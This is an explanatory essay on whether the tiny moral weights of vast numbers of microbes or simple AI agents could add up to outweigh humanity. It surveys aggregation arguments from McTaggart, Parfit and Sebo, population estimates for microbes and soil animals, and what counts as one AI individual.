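# Can tiny moral weights add up to swamp everything else? Microbes, simple AI agents and the problem of aggregation

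## The argument from tiny weights to overwhelming totals

A being has moral status when its interests matter for its own sake, not just because others care about it or have a use for it. Nearly everyone grants moral status to humans, and many people grant it to dogs and pigs. Philosophers now debate whether insects, microbes and computer programs have it too. An individual's moral weight is how much its interests count, on a scale where a typical human is 1.

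The problem of aggregation arises when a very large number of beings each have a very small moral weight. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. A simple software agent picks whichever move raises its score. Both are minimal agents, systems with the simplest goal-directed behaviour that counts as agency on some view. There are so many bacteria, and there could be so many copies of a program, that their total moral weight might exceed that of all humans even if each one's weight were extremely small. If the total were much larger, the interests of bacteria or programs would determine nearly every choice, an outcome called swamping.

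### The premises and the sum

The argument needs four premises.

1. Every minimal agent has a moral weight above zero, or at least some chance of one.
2. Weights add across individuals, so that each further agent makes its group's total larger.
3. The total has no upper limit.
4. We should choose the option with the highest expected total.

Premises 2 and 3 come from the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it. Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it, and an individual's moral weight is how much its welfare can contribute to the sum. Premise 3 is stated separately because a total can keep growing and still stay small. The series 1 + ½ + ¼ + … grows with every term but never exceeds 2. If the contributions of successive bacteria shrank in the same way, their total would stay small no matter how many there were.

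Premise 4 brings in expected value. To find the expected value of an option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives saved, the same as saving ten for certain. Applied to a class of beings whose moral weight is in doubt, the rule gives a short formula:

total = number × probability of having weight × weight if they have it

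Earth has about 10^30 microbes. It also has about eight billion humans, each with a weight of 1 that is not in doubt, so humanity's total is 8 × 10^9. The break-even weight is the weight per individual at which a class's total equals that of all living humans. For microbes it is 8 × 10^9 / 10^30, or 8 × 10^-21, and at any higher weight their total exceeds humanity's. At a weight of 10^-18, a billionth of a billionth of a human's, the microbes' total is 10^12, which is 125 times humanity's. At that weight, even a policy that affected only one microbe in a million would affect interests equal to those of a million people.

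There are two conclusions here, and they need different support. The first is that, in principle, for any weight above zero, some number of agents outweighs humanity. This follows from the premises without any biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* compares it to the Archimedean property of the real numbers, by which any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other. The second conclusion is that the agents that exist now, or soon will, outweigh humanity. That depends on their number and their weight, so a person could accept every premise and still deny it by arguing that a microbe's weight is more like 10^-30.

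### A certain trifle or a remote chance

The formula gives the same total whether the small number is an agent's moral weight or the probability that it has any. In the small-weight form of the problem, each agent certainly has a tiny weight. If every microbe has a weight of 10^-18, the total is 10^12. In the small-chance form, each agent has only a tiny probability of having any weight. If there is a 10^-18 probability that microbes have a full human weight of 1, the total is again 10^12.

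The two cases differ a good deal for someone who has to choose. In the small-weight form, the total of 10^12 is real, and whoever ignores it ignores something that matters. In the small-chance form, by far the most likely total is zero. Microbes of one kind share a build, so whatever makes one of them sentient, or fails to, very probably does the same for the rest. The microbes are therefore close to a single lottery ticket, rather than 10^30 separate tickets of which 10^12 will win, and adding more of them increases the prize without improving the odds.

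Which form a person faces depends largely on what that person thinks moral status rests on. Take an agency-based view, on which pursuing goals is enough. Biologists can watch a bacterium work its way up a sugar gradient, and a programmer can read an agent's goal off its code. The behaviour is not in doubt. What remains uncertain is whether agency this simple suffices for moral status, and that is a question for philosophers. Anyone who answers yes has set the probability at 1 and has only the tiny weight left to worry about. (Anyone who thinks the answer is probably no gets a small probability back, but it is now a doubt about ethics, and no further study of bacteria would remove it.)

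A sentience-based view makes moral status depend on the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which can't be observed directly. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, attributes this difficulty to the problem of other minds, because each of us has direct access to only one mind and the theories that might fill the gap disagree widely. Higher-order thought theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if its owner has a thought about that state, confine consciousness to some animals. Panpsychist theories attribute it to everything. A person who takes both seriously can give microbes an astronomically low probability of sentience but will struggle to defend a probability of exactly zero. So sentience-based views tend to produce the small-chance form. They usually imply a small weight too, since a microbe that did feel something would presumably feel very little.

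### From the oyster to the repugnant conclusion

The idea that enough of a small good outweighs a great one is much older than the debate about microbes. Nineteenth-century utilitarians already added welfare across individuals. One of them, Henry Sidgwick, held that population should grow until total happiness, not average happiness, is greatest (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The Cambridge idealist J. M. E. McTaggart reached the adding premise from a theory of value. In *The Individualism of Value*, McTaggart (1908) argued that value belongs to conscious beings and their states, and that the universe is good or bad only through them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart* explains that "a good universe" could then mean one with a high average or one with a high total, and that he chose the total.

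In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), McTaggart imagined a creature whose life is "oyster-like". It has "very little consciousness" and "a very little excess of pleasure over pain" (quoted in Kraut 2017, *Oysters and Experience Machines*). He compared this life with a human life that lasts a million years and has all the knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure one could ask for. He claimed that the oyster-like life becomes the better of the two if it goes on long enough, and a million times better if it goes on longer still.

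The oyster's goods add up over time within a single life, whereas premise 2 adds value across separate lives. McTaggart also accepted adding across lives. In the same volume he granted that a universe of millions of people with lives barely worth living might be better than one with far fewer people who all live splendidly. He expected some moralists to find this repugnant but saw no reason to think them right. Yet he also held that some amount of love has more value than any amount of anything else, because the value of other goods approaches a ceiling. He therefore rejected premise 3 for mild pleasures. His claims about the oyster and about love are consistent only if even a million years of human life contains less love than it would take to reach that ceiling.

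Derek Parfit made the population version famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and named it the repugnant conclusion. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". Parfit came to it from a puzzle about future people. A woman who postpones pregnancy until she has recovered from an illness will have a healthier child, but a different one, so the delay is not better for anyone in particular. A natural way to explain why she should still wait is to rank outcomes by the quantity of whatever makes life worth living, regardless of who gets it. But on that ranking, enough additional people can make up for any loss in quality of life.

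Parfit had a second route that does not start from the total view:

- In A, everyone has a very good life.
- A+ is A with as many people again, whose lives are good but somewhat less so. The first group loses nothing, and it is hard to see how extra good lives could make things worse.
- B has the same number of people as A+, all at one level, slightly above the average of A+. It does better on both average welfare and equality, so it seems better than A+.

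It follows that B is better than A, though everyone in B is a little worse off than anyone in A. Repeating these steps eventually leads to Z, an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Many philosophers have tried to block the argument, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the repugnant conclusion reports that doing so is surprisingly hard without accepting something equally counterintuitive.

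This second route is harder to apply to microbes. The levelling step moves welfare from the better-off to the worse-off, but a microbe can receive almost none of it if its welfare range, the distance between the best and worst conditions it can be in, is minute. A chain of intermediate creatures, from humans through mice and ants to bacteria, might restore the argument, but someone would have to defend each step. The microbe problem therefore depends more on simple addition than Parfit's does.

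The argument also draws on biocentric ethics, which gives moral status to every living thing on the ground that each has a good of its own, which it can reach or miss whether or not it feels anything. On this view, premise 1 holds for bacteria. But biocentrists have generally not added up the moral weights of vast numbers of organisms. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, remark that deep ecologists such as Arne Naess have long tried to move human interests out of the centre of ethics, but that exterminating humans in favour of microbes goes beyond anything they ordinarily suggest. The swamping argument needs both the biocentrist's broad view of what has moral status and the utilitarian's willingness to add, and few people had both for most of the twentieth century.

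### Sebo's two cases

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, assembled the argument in 2023 and coined the two names that the literature now uses. He starts from classical utilitarianism, which he breaks into three parts. Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Totalism is the view that the world is better when it contains more pleasure and less pain in total. Maximisation is the view that an action is right if and only if it produces the most good. He then adds three factual assumptions. The first is that many beings, including microbes and current AI systems, at least might be sentient. The second is that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare. The third is that other factors affect whom we should prioritise, such as whether we can help them and what indirect effects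 our help would have. Sebo does not think utilitarianism is the whole of morality, and says that he assumes it to keep a complicated question manageable.

In the first case, population A has one million people with one million units of pleasure each, and population B has two million people with 999,999 units each. Sebo thinks most of us would pick B, which has nearly twice the pleasure and only one unit less per person. The next option is four million people with 999,998 units each, then eight million with 999,997, and so on. The total almost doubles at each early step, and it doesn't shrink even at the last step, from two units each to one. The series ends with an unimaginably large population in which everyone has a single unit, which is Parfit's conclusion again.

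The same structure can arise across species. We might have to choose between bringing about a small human population with high average welfare and a very large ant population with low but positive average welfare. If the ants would have more welfare in total, classical utilitarianism implies that we should choose them, all else equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion. The case assumes that the ants are sentient, so it belongs to the small-weight form.

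The second case concerns beings with perhaps a 0.000001% chance of being sentient, which Sebo says are the real test. He builds the case on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. A mugger asks you for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You think it less than 50% likely that he will, so you refuse. He then promises larger and larger sums. Each promise is less believable than the last, but if the sums grow faster than your confidence shrinks, the expected value of handing over the $10 eventually becomes positive. Under standard decision theory, you should then pay.

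Sebo's argument, Pascal's bugging, adapts the mugger case in two steps. First he replaces the money with people: an astronomically low chance of bringing about an astronomically large and happy future population can outweigh a good chance of helping people alive now. Then he replaces those future people, who would certainly be sentient but will probably never exist, with microbes, which certainly exist but are probably not sentient. The mathematics is the same, so if there are enough microbes, a utilitarian should put them first, all else equal. Sebo also combines these doubts by considering a tiny chance of creating future microbes that would each have a tiny chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a tiny amount of welfare.

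In one of his examples, the choice is between a given number of future mammals, a quintillion (10^18) times as many insects, and a septillion (10^24) times as many microbes. The microbes have more total expected welfare than the insects if each microbe has more than a millionth of an insect's, and more than the mammals if each has more than 10^-24 of a mammal's. Someone who favors the mammals therefore has to argue that a microbe's expected welfare is even smaller than that.

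The argument also works with less extreme odds. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, takes an example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, about gnats engineered to live for a few hours in ecstasy. He assumes that these yayflies have a 0.1% chance of being sentient and that each one, if sentient, has a millionth of the pleasure in an average human lifetime. He also assumes that the resources that sustain one human could produce a hundred million yayflies a day, and that a human lives for 100,000 days. Schwitzgebel puts the expected value of the yayflies at a thousand human lifetimes of pleasure, against one for the human. His figures actually multiply to ten thousand, which strengthens his point.

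Sebo and Schwitzgebel draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of sum. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both of his conclusions in theory, though they may escape some of them in practice. Schwitzgebel invites anyone who objects to putting the flies first to consider that classical utilitarianism may be false. The review essay he wrote with Sinnott-Armstrong focuses on a claim both sides can accept, that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization". One can keep the principles and accept that result, or find it absurd and give up a principle.

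Sebo argues that this problem is not only for utilitarians. Anyone who accepts a duty of beneficence (to help others) or of non-maleficence (to avoid harming them) has to decide what to do when we can help or spare either a few large animals or a great many small ones, but not both. Parfit's original problem likewise arises for every theory on which welfare matters at least when all other things are equal. Someone who believes in rights can limit what we may do for the sake of the microbes' total, but still has to decide whether that total counts for anything when no rights are at stake.

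### Which premise each reply denies

People who want to avoid the conclusion have to reject at least one of the four premises, and in most known replies they reject exactly one.

| Reply | What its defenders hold | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Below some level of capacity, an agent has no weight at all | 1 |
| Limited aggregation | Claims may be added against a stronger claim only if each is large enough to be relevant to it | 2 |
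| Bounded value | Further agents add less and less, and their total never passes a ceiling | 3 |
| Lexical superiority | Some human good is better than any amount of what a microbe can have | 3, on a scale where a human counts for 1 |
| Small-probability discounting | Probabilities below some cutoff count as zero when we choose | 4 |

Discounting small probabilities is one way to avoid fanaticism, the view that any certain finite good is worse than any nonzero chance of a sufficiently large good. Sebo's list of ways to avoid the conclusion overlaps with the table. Rejecting totalism means rejecting premise 2 or premise 3, and rejecting maximisation means rejecting premise 4. Rejecting hedonism is a less direct challenge to premise 1, which places the welfare of an ant and that of a human on a common scale. It may allow us to deny that the two are comparable.

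Ranking outcomes by average welfare avoids the rebugnant conclusion, since a world of ants has a low average. But it doesn't help when the populations being compared are the same size, because the average and the total then always give the same ranking. The 10^30 microbes already exist, so if we choose between helping them and helping humans, and no one comes into existence or dies as a result, the average view favours the microbes exactly when the total view does.

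Whether a reply works depends on the form of the problem. Discounting small probabilities does not help with the small-weight form, which takes it as certain that each bacterium has a tiny moral weight. A threshold for having moral weight does exclude agents known to fall below it. But anyone unsure where the threshold lies must allow some small chance that bacteria are above it, which brings back the small-chance form of the problem.

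## How many minimal agents there are, and what counts as one

The formula for a class's total starts with the number of individuals in it. Biologists have estimated that number for microbes and for several kinds of small animal, and their main estimates for microbes differ by a factor of about five. The number is much more uncertain for AI, because it isn't clear what would count as one individual.

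### Microbes, worms and mites

Prokaryotes are bacteria and archaea, the single-celled organisms without a nucleus. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998), in *Prokaryotes*, found that nearly all of them live in seawater, soil, and the sediment and rock underneath. They multiplied the density of cells in each habitat by its volume. For example, the upper 200 metres of the open ocean contain 7.2 × 10^22 millilitres of water with about 500,000 cells in each, which makes 3.6 × 10^28 cells. The planet's total came to between 4 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^30. Prokaryotes living in animals add little to this. The colons of all humans together hold about 4 × 10^23 bacteria, less than a ten-millionth of the total.

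Most of the cells in this estimate live where Whitman and colleagues had few measurements. They put 3.55 × 10^30 cells in marine sediments, using a depth profile based mostly on samples from the Pacific. For the ground more than eight metres down, three methods gave estimates that differed by up to a factor of ten. One of the higher estimates, 2.5 × 10^30, starts from the cells that float in groundwater, which they put at 1.46 × 10^27. They calculated that only 0.058% of the microbes in an aquifer float freely while the rest cling to the sediment, so they multiplied the groundwater count by about 1,700.

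Flemming and Wuertz (2019), in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, give a lower total of 1.2 × 10^30. Much of the drop comes from the deep seabed, which they estimate holds 4 × 10^29 cells, about a ninth of Whitman and colleagues' figure. For seawater, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined three newer datasets and arrived at 1.2 × 10^29 cells, the same as the 1998 figure. They are much less sure about deep continental rock, and mainly for that reason their estimate for the mass of all bacteria, 70 billion tonnes of carbon, could be wrong by a factor of ten.

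Leaving out the deep microbes on the ground that they hardly do anything would make little difference to the comparison with humans. Whitman and colleagues calculated that subsurface cells renew themselves only once every one to two thousand years on average, compared with every 6 to 25 days for cells near the ocean surface. On Flemming and Wuertz's figures, excluding the deep subsurface removes 7 × 10^29 cells and leaves about 4.5 × 10^29. That reduces the total by less than a factor of three, while microbes outnumber humans by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

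Small animals are far less numerous. Their nervous systems make them more than minimal agents, but they are useful for comparison. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther) estimates that there are 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, the tiny roundworms that are the most abundant animals on Earth, using a map that predicts their density from soil, climate and vegetation. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the data behind the map, which now total 6,825 samples from the top 15 centimetres of soil. The median density is 44 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil in hot deserts and 2,695 in tundra. The estimate excludes nematodes that live deeper in the soil or in the sea.

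Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) gathered measurements of arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites, from about 500 sites for *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. They estimate that soils hold 1 × 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two, and that those living above ground add little to the number. They warn that researchers tend to sample in rich countries and in seasons when the animals are plentiful. More than 95% of the soil arthropods are mites, which are relatives of spiders, or springtails, which zoologists class apart from insects, so the estimate should not be read as a number of insects. Fewer than 5 × 10^17 are anything else, and about 5 × 10^16 of those are ants.

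### What each individual would have to weigh

The table gives break-even weights for a human population of 8.3 billion. The last row is for a hypothetical one billion AI instances, each a running copy of a system.

| Class | Number | Source of the number | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes, higher estimate | 6 × 10^30 | Whitman and colleagues | 1.4 × 10^-21 |
| Prokaryotes, lower estimate | 1.2 × 10^30 | Flemming and Wuertz | 7 × 10^-21 |
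| Prokaryotes, round figure | 10^30 | | 8 × 10^-21 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | Van den Hoogen and colleagues | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | Rosenberg and colleagues | 8 × 10^-10 |
| Ants, except those in trees | 5 × 10^16 | Rosenberg and colleagues | 2 × 10^-7 |
| AI instances | 10^9 | supposed | 8.3 |

Biologists' disagreement about how many microbes there are changes the break-even moral weight by a factor of about five, while disagreement about a microbe's actual moral weight spans many orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the count therefore gives little support to someone who wants to deny that microbes swamp humanity.

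These figures apply to the small-weight form as they stand. In the small-chance form, the last column gives the break-even value of the probability multiplied by the weight. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and other minds on his website Reducing Suffering, once ran this version of the sum. He thought he could not reasonably put the probability that bacteria are sentient below 10^-8, nor the chance that he would then weigh them about equally with large animals below 10^-2. He rounded the combined discount down to 10^-12 to be cautious and applied it to 5 × 10^30 bacteria. The result was the equivalent of 5 × 10^18 humans. To bring it down to the number of people alive, he would have had to cut his discount by a further factor of 600 million. (He no longer accepts this sum, because of a problem with averaging over uncertain weights.)

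### Software and the cost of a copy

The AI row is very different from the others. If a billion instances were running at once, each would have to count for more than eight people to match humanity's total weight. If each counted for a millionth of a person, the billion together would count for a thousand people. Matching humanity at that weight would take 8.3 × 10^15 instances, or a million for every person alive.

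So an AI population of around a billion would not swamp humanity if each system had only a tiny weight. Anyone who thinks present AI systems already have a large claim on us needs an argument about what a single system is like, rather than how many there are. They would have to show that one instance might weigh as much as a human or more.

The worry that AI systems will swamp everything else is therefore mostly about growth in their numbers. In a 2023 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sebo said that there are quintillions of insects and that there could one day be more AI systems than insects. His insect figure is a little higher than Rosenberg and colleagues' numbers imply. With one quintillion (10^18) AI systems, the break-even weight would be 8 × 10^-9. A population of a billion that doubled every year would reach 8.3 × 10^15 in 23 years and 10^18 in 30.

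How plausible this is depends on how much hardware each agent needs. Running a million copies of a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) for every person would take an extraordinary amount of expensive hardware. But a minimal agent can be far simpler. Suppose everything it stores about its surroundings and its score fits into 100 bytes. A machine with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 800 million such agents, and a modern graphics processor could easily update each of them once a second. About ten million of these machines would hold 8.3 × 10^15 agents, or a million per person. The project would be expensive and serve little purpose, but it would not require any new technology.

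But a millionth of a human is a generous weight for a 100-byte program. At 10^-18, the weight used earlier for a microbe, matching the total weight of humanity would take 8.3 × 10^27 agents, and holding them would take more than a billion such machines for every person on Earth. Microbes already exist, and nobody has to pay for them. Someone who thinks a bacterium and a very simple program have the same, almost negligible weight should therefore worry about bacteria long before programs.

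### Which part of an AI system is the individual

A bacterium has a membrane, so it is fairly clear where one ends and the next begins. In an AI system, several things could count as one agent. The model is the file of numbers that training produced, and an instance is a running copy of that file. One instance usually serves many conversations at once, none of which has access to the others. Within a conversation, the system may start sub-agents, each with its own part of the task and its own working memory. The smallest candidate is the forward pass, a single run through the network that produces one token (a word or part of a word).

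The choice of what counts as one agent can change the total by many orders of magnitude. For example, a service might run one model on 100,000 instances. Each instance might handle 100 conversations at a time, with five sub-agents per conversation and each sub-agent producing 50 tokens a second.

| Unit | Number | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 8.3 × 10^9 |
| Instance | 100,000 | 83,000 |
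| Conversation | 10 million | 830 |
| Sub-agent | 50 million | 170 |
| Forward pass, over one day | 2.2 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^-5 |

On an agency-based view, the individual should be whatever pursues a goal. That seems to rule out the model, which does nothing until somebody runs it. Counting models would be like counting genomes instead of bacteria. The instance is also a poor candidate, because its hundred conversations may have unrelated aims, and an operator could regroup them on other hardware without affecting any of them. A conversation is a better candidate because its earlier parts shape its later ones, much as a bacterium's behaviour depends on how the sugar around it now compares with the sugar a moment ago. Sub-agents are similar if they work on their own for long enough. A forward pass can hardly pursue a goal by itself, since it ends as soon as it has produced its token.

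Sentience-based views leave the question of what counts as one subject more open. If experiences are brief and a subject is just a series of them, then a model's experiences, if it has any, might each occur within a single forward pass. But even a forward pass has no clear boundary, because the hardware typically processes many conversations together.

The last row of the table is misleading because it adds up a whole day's passes but counts each human only once. At any given moment, 50 million passes are in progress, one for each sub-agent. If we divide human lives into moments of the same length, a fiftieth of a second, humanity lives through 3.6 × 10^16 of them in a day, and the break-even weight of a pass (measured against a human moment) returns to 170. Dividing a conversation into thousands of passes also divides whatever welfare it had, so the total rises only if we give each pass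 the weight of the whole conversation.

The same applies to any other change of unit. Redescribing the same events should not change the total, so the number and the weight have to refer to the same unit. An estimate goes wrong if it multiplies the number of forward passes by a weight drawn from an intuition about a whole conversation. The choice of unit can still matter. If sub-agents are separate subjects, each with a full share of welfare, then a conversation with five of them contains more welfare than a conversation with one. But that is a claim about the system itself, and it needs its own evidence.

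Microbes raise the timing problem as well. Whitman and colleagues estimate that 1.7 × 10^30 new cells form each year, so about 1.4 × 10^32 form during an eighty-year human life, some thirty times as many as are alive at any moment on their figures. If a shorter life contains proportionately less welfare, this turnover adds nothing to the total. Tomasik raises a possible exception. For a creature that lives a few hours, dying may be the worst thing that happens to it and may take up a good part of its life. He leaves open whether dying is bad for a bacterium in the way it is for an animal. If it is, the number of deaths matters in its own right, and shorter lives make the total worse.

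### Whether exact duplicates count twice

Two runs of a program on the same input can go through exactly the same steps, whereas two bacteria always differ in some molecule or other. 80,000 Hours asks whether beings that can copy themselves are one person or several. Anyone adding up moral weights has to decide whether a second, identical run adds anything to the total.

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than one. Part of his case is ethical. If the universe is so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere, and identical experiences count only once, then hurting someone adds no suffering to the world because the same suffering exists elsewhere. Nothing anyone does could change the amount of pain in the world. That is hard to believe, but a defender of the single-experience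 view can reply that we don't know whether the universe is that large, or that an unwelcome conclusion may still be true.

Whether identical experiences count once or separately matters much more for counting minimal agents than for counting humans. Two people are never in the same state, so the number of humans is the same either way. But a very simple agent has few possible states: with 20 bits of memory, it has 2^20, or about a million. If identical experiences count once, a population of such agents can never have more than about a million experiences at a time, however many copies are running. Even if each experience had the full weight of a human's, the total would stay far below humanity's 8.3 billion. On this view, these agents couldn't swamp humans in either the small-weight or the small-chance form of the problem.

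The view that identical experiences count only once might even apply to bacteria. Their molecules differ, but on this view only differences in experience matter. If a bacterium that felt anything could feel only that things were getting better or getting worse, then the experiences of 10^30 bacteria would count as two. This way of avoiding the swamping problem is hard to accept, however, because it implies that if one bacterium is already suffering in a certain way, it makes no difference whether a trillion others suffer in exactly that way too.

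Counting duplicates as one is harder to justify on agency-based views. Two bacteria in the same internal state are swimming towards different sugar, and one can succeed where the other fails, so it is natural to count two goals and two agents. Two programs running in lockstep are a harder case, because neither can ever do better than the other.

Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. Engineers sometimes run one calculation on several processors at once to guard against faults. On his view, there are several experiences if the processors are entirely separate and one if they form a single machine. Since a designer could link them to any degree in between, he concludes that there could be, say, one and a half experiences.

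### Cells inside bodies and cells in colonies

If a bacterium counts because of what a single cell can do, it is hard to see why human cells should not count too. Tomasik points out that they can also suffer injury and stress. A white blood cell chases a bacterium by following a chemical trail, which is at least as good an example of goal-directed behaviour as anything the bacterium does.

Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, estimate that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells, a 60-kilogram woman 28 trillion, and a ten-year-old child 17 trillion. About 29 trillion of the man's cells are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus and mostly drift in the blood. Someone who thinks these do too little to be agents would count the other 7 trillion, roughly half of which are white blood cells. *Revised Estimates for the Number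 of Human and Bacteria Cells* roughly checks such figures by dividing a body mass of about 100 kilograms by a typical cell mass of 10^-12 to 10^-11 kilograms, which gives between 10^13 and 10^14 cells.

Humans have about 30 trillion cells each, or about 2.5 × 10^23 in total, but free-living microbes outnumber those cells by about four million to one. Suppose every cell, microbial or human, weighs 10^-18. The cells in one body then add 0.00003 to that person's weight of 1, and the cells of all humanity add 250,000 to a total of 8.3 billion, which is still far short of the microbes' 10^12. Counting nested agents therefore doesn't make humanity outweigh the microbes. This holds in the small-chance form too, because whatever makes a bacterium matter would probably also make a white blood cell matter, so both totals would rise.

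Tomasik mentions the objection that the cells of a large organism are not autonomous enough to be individuals, so the whole organism counts as one individual. He replies that sperm cells seem autonomous, and that other cells may compete with each other as individuals do. The objection can also be raised against counting each microbe separately. Flemming and Wuertz estimate that between 40% and 80% of the world's bacteria and archaea live in biofilms, communities of cells that they consider much more highly organised than single cells. If cells stop counting as individuals when they join a larger whole, perhaps each biofilm is one agent.

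The total stays large even if each biofilm counts as one agent. Suppose that 80% of cells live in biofilms, which is the high estimate, and that each biofilm has a million cells. The biofilms then contribute only about 10^24 agents, but the 20% of cells that live alone still number 2.4 × 10^29. The total cannot fall below that number, however large the biofilms are. The break-even weight therefore rises only fivefold, from 7 × 10^-21 to 3.5 × 10^-20.

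If the cells in a body count separately from the person, and each has 3 × 10^-14 of a person's moral weight, then the body's 30 trillion cells together weigh as much as the person. At any higher weight they would outweigh the person, and a doctor would have to consider a treatment's effects on the patient's cells before its effects on the patient. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to keep the weight of a cell below 3 × 10^-14. But microbes together match humanity at a weight of 8 × 10^-21 each, about four million times smaller, so they can outweigh all humans together even if no one's cells outweigh the person they belong to.

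## How much weight one minimal agent could carry

Someone who doubts that microbes swamp humanity can accept that there are 10^30 of them and still argue that each one's moral weight is below the break-even figure of 8 × 10^-21. But they need a reason to put the weight at, say, 10^-25 rather than 10^-15. Nobody has intuitions about numbers that small, so the reason has to come from some feature of the agent that determines its moral weight.

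### Capacity for welfare and level of status

A bacterium might matter little because very little can go well or badly for it, or because what does go well or badly for it matters less than the same thing would in a person. Jason Schukraft separated these two ideas in a 2020 framework for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping humans and animals. An individual's capacity for welfare is its welfare range, which Schukraft restricts to the normal variation among typical members of its species. The extreme pleasures that a genetically engineered pig might one day feel therefore don't count towards the capacity of pigs alive now. An individual's level of moral status is how much a given unit of its welfare matters.

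The philosopher Peter Singer thinks there are no levels of moral status. On his unitarian view, two pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, whoever feels them. He still expects a human dying of cancer to suffer more than a mouse would, because the human anticipates more, remembers more and understands what is happening. Shelly Kagan, who defends the opposing, hierarchical view, argues that the features that give a being moral status come in degrees, and that we should expect beings with more of them to count for more. The same pain would then be less bad in a mouse than in a person.

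One of Kagan's arguments is about equality. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 and a human's can reach 100. A mouse at 9 is doing nearly as well as a mouse can, while a human at 10 is doing terribly. A unitarian who gives priority to whoever is worse off has to help the mouse first, which Kagan finds impossible to take seriously. If the best bacterial life has 10^-18 of the welfare in a good human life, then even a single bacterium would have priority over nearly every human. Kagan avoids this result by giving the lesser creature a lower status. Dropping the priority for the worse off would also avoid it, and the plain sum in the swamping argument doesn't include that priority anyway.

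Schukraft's status-adjusted welfare lets both sides use one scale. It multiplies welfare by a number between 0 and 1 for the moral status of the being that has it. If a bacterium had 10^-12 of a human's welfare range and a status of 10^-5, its moral weight would be 10^-17. A unitarian gives every being that matters a status of 1, so the whole discount has to come from the welfare range.

Moral status alone is unlikely to reduce a microbe's weight enough. Kagan conjectures that there are only about six levels of status, partly because people could not apply a finer scale in practice. With six levels there are five steps, so each step down would have to divide weight by more than 10,000 for the lowest level to fall below 8 × 10^-21. If each step divides weight by ten, the lowest level is 10^-5, and a microbe's welfare range would also have to be below 8 × 10^-16 of a human's for its combined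 weight to fall below that threshold.

A weight also measures only how much could be at stake for an individual. So Vasco Grilo, who writes about animal welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum, multiplies the size of a population by its welfare range and by a factor for how well the animals' lives actually go (*Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, 2025). A class with an enormous total weight could contain almost no welfare if all its members' lives were close to neutral.

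### What each basis gives a bacterium

A bacterium that feels nothing has no moral weight on a sentience-based view, but on an agency-based view its weight depends on which feature we measure.

| Basis for the weight | A bacterium that feels nothing | A simple program that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare range, if welfare is pleasure and pain | 0 | 0 |
| Welfare range, if welfare is getting what one wants | Above 0, if swimming towards sugar is a way of wanting it | Above 0, on a similar condition |
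| Neuron count | 0 | 0, unless simulated neurons count |
| Complexity | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Degree of agency | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Body mass | Above 0 | No body of its own |
| Resource use | Above 0 | Above 0 |

Neuron counts are only a rough guide to moral weight, though they give the answer most people want about bacteria. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure, according to Grilo's comments on Jim Buhler's *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* (2026). Another commenter, Riccardo Zucco, points out that most of them are in the cerebellum and mainly control a large body. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) raises a similar doubt about the human brain. Much of the cortex processes high-resolution vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else and to have the same moral status.

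Assigning moral weight by complexity requires a way to measure complexity. One option is genome length. A typical bacterial genome has a few million letters and a human genome about three billion, so a bacterium would have roughly a thousandth of a person's moral weight. But an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person, so by the same measure it would have about five times the moral weight.

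Degree of agency has no natural unit either. The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent's preferences by assigning each outcome a number, such that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. Multiplying all the numbers by a thousand leaves the agent's choices the same, so we can't use them to compare how strongly two agents want something. Some methods make the comparison by rescaling everyone's preferences to have equal influence, but Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind. On such a method, 10^30 bacteria would get as much weight as 10^30 complex minds. To give the thermostat less weight, we would have to appeal to its simplicity, and so we would need a measure of complexity.

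Some people doubt that crude agency gives a being any moral weight. Schukraft notes that if simple desires are enough, spiders qualify, which may be a reason to doubt that agency is enough. He adds that a low standard would also include OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, although in 2020 people widely agreed that no existing program had moral status.

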